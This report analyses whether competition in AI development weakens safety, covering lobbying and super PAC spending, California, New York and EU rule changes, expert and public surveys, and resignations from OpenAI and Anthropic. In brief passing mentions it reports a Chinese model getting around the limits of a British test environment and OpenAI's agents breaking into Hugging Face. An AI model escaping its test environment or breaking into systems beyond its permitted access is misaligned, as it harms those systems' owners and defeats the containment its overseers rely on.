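In both cases, the American programme continued after the fear that had justified it had ended. The two cases don't show that such fears are usually wrong, because those fears look like false alarms only in hindsight.

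Washington has also underestimated a rival's progress. In 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Starting the American bomb project was a reasonable precaution given what scientists knew in 1939.

Satellite photographs of launch sites ended the belief in a missile gap, at least among officials. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite images can reveal a large data center but not what its owner is training there, so a false alarm about AI could last longer.

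### Whether losing to a less careful rival would be worse

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still favor it, because they think a less careful rival would otherwise win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

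A simple formula shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the probability that the United States gets there first, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the risk if China does. The total risk is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a careful pace *p* is 60 percent, *a* is 10 percent and *b* is 30 percent. The total risk is then 18 percent. If racing raises *p* to 80 percent and leaves *b* unchanged, it lowers the total risk only if *a* stays below 15 percent. If China responds by hurrying too, and *b* rises to 40 percent, *a* must stay below 12.5 percent. If China is not really racing, so that the United States would win 95 percent of the time at a careful pace, even a race that guaranteed victory would lower the total risk only if *a* stayed below 11 percent.

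The argument therefore depends on China being a serious contender for the same goal, which the size of the gap makes more plausible than AI Plus does. It also depends on Chinese developers being clearly less careful. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. But she adds that leading Chinese companies have recently become more careful. Tencent, for example, published an 81-page report, including independent tests, on its latest model. A Chinese model got around the limits of a British test environment in August, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

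*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions further premises of Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict that did bearable damage. The American government would also have to want a safety regime once it was ahead. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. That is a reason to want a democracy to win regardless of the risk of accidents, but an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

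Finally, the leader has to use its lead to work on safety, and the lead has to be long enough to help. If Raschka's figure of 93 days is roughly right and Chinese developers kept up their pace, American developers could stop for about three months before losing first place. If all American developers joined a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November, they would use up almost half of that time.

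## Company influence and the making of AI rules

Fear of losing to China gives politicians one reason not to regulate AI developers, and pressure from the companies may give them another. Link 4 holds only if companies try to influence the rules, the rules become weaker or arrive later, and the companies' efforts or the fear of a rival cause the change. Public filings record the companies' attempts well, but it is much harder to establish what caused a change in the rules.

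### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the US government. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

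Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

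These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 2,000 times what the three companies spent on lobbying in the same months. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and some of the money was spent lobbying on other matters, such as data centers and government contracts.

### Campaign money on both sides

Much more money has gone into elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm a16z, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's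 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic does not allow the nonprofit to spend the company's gifts on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaign against candidates they consider too friendly to the industry.

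Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The groups had spent less than half that amount on races by early November. Gage's figures from election filings show $27.9 million from the side favoring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favoring stricter rules. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

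The election filings clearly show that AI companies and their investors try to influence AI rules, but also that the industry is divided about which rules it wants. This division contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who leads a group campaigning for AI safety, told Project On Government Oversight, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

### California and New York

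State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

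Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency from the bill and to bar the attorney general from suing developers over poor safety before any harm had occurred. In August 2024, legislators removed the agency and granted most of the second request. Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

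A year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. The final law allows something similar for incident reports, where companies can follow a federal rule if California approves it.

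New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047. That December, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn it into a copy of SB 53. She signed it later that month, after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
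| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for repeat violations | 30 percent of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, which a developer with billions in revenue could treat as a minor expense.

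Both states therefore ended up with much weaker laws than the bills their legislatures first passed, but stricter rules than in 2023, when neither had any law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact such a law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws, citing competition from China. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

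President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold some federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that the order served industry lobbyists who want to avoid any constraints. This is an opinion about whom the order helped, and it doesn't show who brought the order about. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and it did not stop Illinois from passing an AI law.

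Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become milder. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override these laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The European postponement

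The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

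The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay that November. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The companies got no pause for general-purpose models, whose developers had been subject to the Act since August 2025. The law also banned apps that create fake nude images.

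The exception for general-purpose models matters for Link 4 because the postponed duties mainly protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, while the rules meant to prevent catastrophes from frontier models took effect on time.

### Whether influence caused the changes

Companies ask for many things, including some that officials already want, so a company getting what it requested isn't enough to show influence. The best-documented case of influence is the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. Anthropic requested changes, the new text largely followed its request, and the bill's author said he had acted on it. This shows influence more clearly than it shows the effect of a race. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic asked for the changes because of a competitor, and it accepted the bill after getting them.

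Newsom's veto is harder to explain. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Yet SB 53, which he later signed, also concentrates on the largest developers, so the focus on large models can't have been his whole objection. Lobbying may have helped persuade him, but some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, and an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended the emphasis on transparency that SB 53 adopted.

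Concern for small firms explains only part of why the rules were weakened. It is a good reason to exempt those firms, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. But it doesn't justify cutting the fines for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Opponents of SB 1047 had a better argument about start-ups that build on large models, because strict rules might have discouraged developers from sharing those models.

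Hochul's changes brought New York's rules close to California's, and companies have an interest in following one standard instead of two. She may also have wanted to avoid a federal lawsuit, because Trump signed his order, which people had expected for weeks, in the same week that Transformer reported on her plans. If so, the fear of a foreign rival could have weakened the RAISE Act indirectly, since the order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI.

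The order is the clearest sign that rivalry is being used to oppose rules, but its language about rivalry may be a justification more than a motive. Politicians use the same language to defend regulation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying that his bill to regulate frontier developers would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI." And when senators had to vote on the ban itself, 99 opposed it despite company lobbying and talk of China.

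Unfinished technical standards are a strong competing explanation for the delay in Europe. Companies were meant to use these standards to show that they complied, but the bodies writing them had fallen well behind schedule. A company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to test for it. European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States and China, which probably made a delay more attractive, but the late standards could have caused a similar delay without any race.

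The evidence that companies changed the rules is good for SB 1047's amendments, moderate for the two state laws and weak for the European delay. The evidence that a *race* caused the changes is weaker in every case except Trump's order, which gives rivalry as its reason.

### Companies that support binding rules

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has paid for campaigns for stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended RAISE Act, while also asking for a federal law. But OpenAI's president funded a network that spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the Act. It therefore makes little sense to treat the industry, or even one company, as having a single position.

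This complicates Link 4 because developers who feel trapped in a race may welcome a law that slows everyone, so more pressure might increase their support for regulation. If that effect were strong enough, Link 4 would be wrong about frontier developers, though it could still be right about governments.

But the laws that developers have supported place little burden on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. In 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the part of a bill that would have let a state sue over poor safety before an accident. Amodei's proposed speed limits would be a far greater burden, but no legislature has yet come close to passing them, so his support for them is untested.

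The largest donors against regulation, Andreessen and Horowitz, also don't fit the simple picture of a race, because they have a clear profit motive but it isn't clear that they fear coming second. They invest in many AI companies, most of which are not competing to build the most capable model. They may be donating to protect start-ups from costs, or to protect the value of their investments, whether or not anyone is racing to AGI. According to Gage, their side also argues that regulation would entrench the big developers and help China.

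### What the midterms tested

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge describes the strategy as raising a huge fund, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and punishing those who want unwelcome regulation.

Bores was the main target. He ran in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally.

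Leading the Future did badly in the November elections. In South Carolina it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By Gage's count, the network took part in three competitive races and lost all of them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive. Most of the network's other candidates ran in safe seats, where a victory doesn't show whether the spending helped.

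Its opponents' record is weaker than it looks. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together won 11 out of 11 campaigns against candidates, but that counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him, so the campaigns targeted only ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

Public First is a useful comparison because it supported candidates from both parties. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, while four of the five Republicans lost. Party was probably much more important than the group's money or message, since its Republicans should have done better if either had decided these races.

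The advertisements also had little to do with AI, so voters who responded to them were not choosing an AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic branch praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another AI-funded advertisement praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

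Communities voted more directly on data centers, and opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most votes. Both can be true, because a voter can care about AI and still choose their usual party. Opposition to a local data center may come from worries about electricity bills rather than a wish for safer models.

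The elections are good evidence that AI money could not reliably buy seats in 2026. They are weaker evidence against Link 4, because campaign money can also work by frightening legislators before they vote on a bill. If the threat succeeds, no money has to be spent and nothing appears in the filings. The threat is probably less convincing now. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less, and Stan reports that even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

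### What is pending in Congress

The current Congress has at least 99 AI-related bills, according to a count that Project On Government Oversight cites. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This is not much evidence of company influence, since Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

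The most important bill on frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53, so the federal bill is stronger than the state law on this point. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state, so it could strengthen regulation now and still prevent a state from going further later.

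Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Hashim expects them to pass tougher rules within months, including compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Gage reports that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House with Public First's support, so he can vote on them.

Trump could still veto such a bill. The day after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats would win up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With that many seats, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. If both houses passed a strict bill and the president rejected it because of China, that would be better evidence for Link 4 than any case so far.

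## Surveys of experts and testimony from insiders

Members of Congress have few measurements of developers' safety effort but hear many opinions. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of racing, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning and promised a bill to pause AI development. Surveys can show how many experts and voters share such worries. There are far fewer insiders, but some of them saw the companies' decisions.

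### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

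To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues found some experts in a database of authors and conference participants, and others through recommendations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. They invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, of whom 20 percent took part. They acknowledge that people who volunteer may worry more about AI than other experts do. Only nine panelists said they worked at a frontier AI company.

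Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 of them claimed to know about "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. These five risks had the highest average severity:

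| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent | 8.9 to 18.1 |

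The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. Its high severity rating came from people who claimed to know about it. They may understand the danger better, or may have studied it because it already worried them.

"Catastrophe" also had a broad definition: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. One panelist pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would qualify. The 16.6 percent is therefore not an estimate of human extinction risk.

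The panel expected "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions to cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition to about 7 percent. One expert thought that developers could ease the race cheaply by jointly owning an insurance company that set minimum standards and policed its members, but was less hopeful about rivalry between states. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so some experts may have imagined much stricter rules than others did.

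For nearly all the risks, the experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and public bodies such as governments and regulators were most responsible. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues worry that developers and regulators could fail together, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. This concern combines Links 3 and 4, but it is the researchers' interpretation that the ratings do not test.

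### Experts who have read the same papers

Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Because the definition already includes this increased risk, the experts estimated how much harm such a race would do and were not asked whether competition makes developers less careful.

The panel also overlaps with the people who developed the theory. Stephen Cave, who co-wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was a panelist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han, who helped run the two-player race experiment, co-wrote the panel study, and many of the study's authors also served on the panel. Saeri and colleagues cite the Armstrong and Askell papers to explain why competition discourages precautions. One panelist drew on the car and chemical industries, as Hendrycks and colleagues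 did with the Pinto and Bhopal. Another changed their scores after reading the other experts' comments.

People who study AI races naturally know this literature, and they may be right. But their agreement is worth less than the same agreement among people who reached their views separately. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

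*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 68 experts and an invented correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. The intervals in the table do not allow for errors that the whole panel shares.

### What AI researchers worry about

A broader survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. About 7.6 percent started the survey and 5.3 percent finished, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risks such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. A race between developers was not among the 15 most common categories, although 4 percent named the concentration of power.

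These answers contradict the Delphi panel less than they seem to, because a researcher may worry most about criminals using AI and still think that competition makes companies careless. The survey also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and 77 percent of its respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Still, it shows that the views of a panel of risk specialists don't represent the views of AI researchers in general. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize earlier surveys that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, because such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty.

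According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 percent of machine learning researchers thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did. In a smaller survey cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of 475 members of a leading AI association prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. Neither result shows that rivalry causes the neglect of safety, because researchers could be just as dissatisfied with how a monopolist handled it.

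### What the public and security experts want

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

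Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Offered four options on pace, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

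These polls are more useful as evidence for Link 4 than for Link 3, because ordinary voters cannot see how companies test their models. If 86 percent of the public supports safety standards, lack of public support can't explain why Congress has not passed any. But voters may care more about other issues, or disagree about which standards they want. Support might also fall if the poll question mentioned losing a lead to China.

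All three polls followed weeks of alarming news. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after Coxon's post. But the news probably doesn't explain all of the public's unease, because the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

People with government experience are also uneasy about the risks of pursuing AI leadership. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, presents a survey of 111 national security professionals conducted between April and July 2026. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61 percent put the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning at least 10 million deaths, at or above the level they would accept. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*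 (2026), describes this level as their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership.

The 61 percent includes people who thought the risk was exactly at their limit, so it does not mean a majority wanted to stop. The press release's title also goes beyond this finding, which compares two of each person's opinions and doesn't measure how much priority anyone gives to safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an AI race, supported the survey.

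### Resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In reply, Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

Leike is a good witness for Link 3 because he ran the team that needed the chips. His account agrees with what Kahn's sources told Fortune, though some of them may have been his former colleagues. But he blamed products rather than rivals, and a monopolist with a popular product might have made the same choice. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, so he soon stood to benefit if OpenAI looked careless, though he may have chosen Anthropic because he thought it was more careful.

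Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, put more of the blame on rivalry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

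The published accounts of Coxon's warning describe motives and culture but do not identify a test that either company shortened because of a rival. He worked on training, so he would have seen how fast the companies wanted to go, but not necessarily how they decided whether a model was safe to release.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that its staff really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. His testimony concerns the danger rather than a race, but that of Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, is more relevant to Link 2. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

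Marks and Hubinger spoke out two months before their employer sold shares to the public, when bad publicity could have hurt the company and perhaps their own finances. This makes them more credible than executives who warn about competitors while asking for favorable rules. But people who work at a company they consider dangerous have a motive to believe that its rivals are worse.

The complaints extend beyond these two companies. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) mentions former Google DeepMind employees among those who say that developers don't take safety seriously enough. But people who leave in protest are a small and unusual group, and colleagues who are satisfied with their company's precautions seldom write open letters saying so.

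### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic's staff

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 26, 2026; updated December 1), Zarkesh argues that good intentions can drive a race. If Anthropic's staff believe their company is the most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety.

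Zarkesh adds that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if it leads and 30 percent if a rival does. Racing would raise its chance of leading from a third to a half, but add 2 percentage points to both risks. By these estimates, racing lowers the total risk from 23.3 to 22 percent. If Anthropic thought the risk under a rival was only 15 percent, racing would raise the total from 13.3 to 14.5 percent, and it would no longer have a safety argument for racing.

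Zarkesh, Coxon and Marks all describe a belief at Anthropic that its rivals are less responsible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes how this kind of self-trust encourages haste. Their agreement is good evidence that the belief is common at Anthropic, though three people from one company may have absorbed the same culture.

Zarkesh offers two examples of safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. One is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, for which the company itself cited rivalry as a reason. The other is its reversal of a plan to end "zero data retention", under which it does not store certain customers' data. Stored data can help a developer detect misuse, so the reversal may have weakened a safeguard, but it also protected customers' privacy. If customers got their way by threatening to leave, competition served them but left everyone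 else somewhat worse off, much as it did at New York's garages.

The letter's largest claim is that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to learn from. Testing that claim requires an estimate of how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh's two years at the company and hundreds of conversations after leaving don't provide one.

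Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work. That makes the letter more believable than a wholly hostile one. Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider.

Zarkesh feared that Anthropic would find it hard to trust its competitors and would always have reasonable objections to any method of pacing. He called OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity figures "a true olive branch". Kaplan replied for Anthropic three days after Zarkesh updated the letter, giving Anthropic's own figures and its objections to perplexity. The reply gives some support to each side of Zarkesh's argument.

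### How opinion compares with measurement

Insider testimony and company records agree most closely on Link 2. Marks's explanation matches Anthropic's written refusal to commit to some safeguards unilaterally, and after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring releases forward.

On Link 3, opinion goes further than the evidence. Coxon says that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating their rivals than about safety, yet both companies have since delayed work on their most capable models. A member of the Delphi panel called competition a major factor in the death of Adam Raine, but the claim by Raine's parents that OpenAI rushed its tests to beat Google remains an allegation. There is also no measured figure to compare with the panel's estimate of a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Studies of other industries found that competition had fairly small effects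 on safety, but none covered a disaster on that scale. The panel could still be right, because a small loss of care could do enormous harm if the technology is dangerous enough.

A better survey could adapt Hill and Stein's imagined-rival experiment for staff at several frontier developers, asking about safety tests and promising anonymity. It could also ask how many days of planned testing each developer's last model lost, and why. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would concern specific decisions that outsiders could later check against company records.
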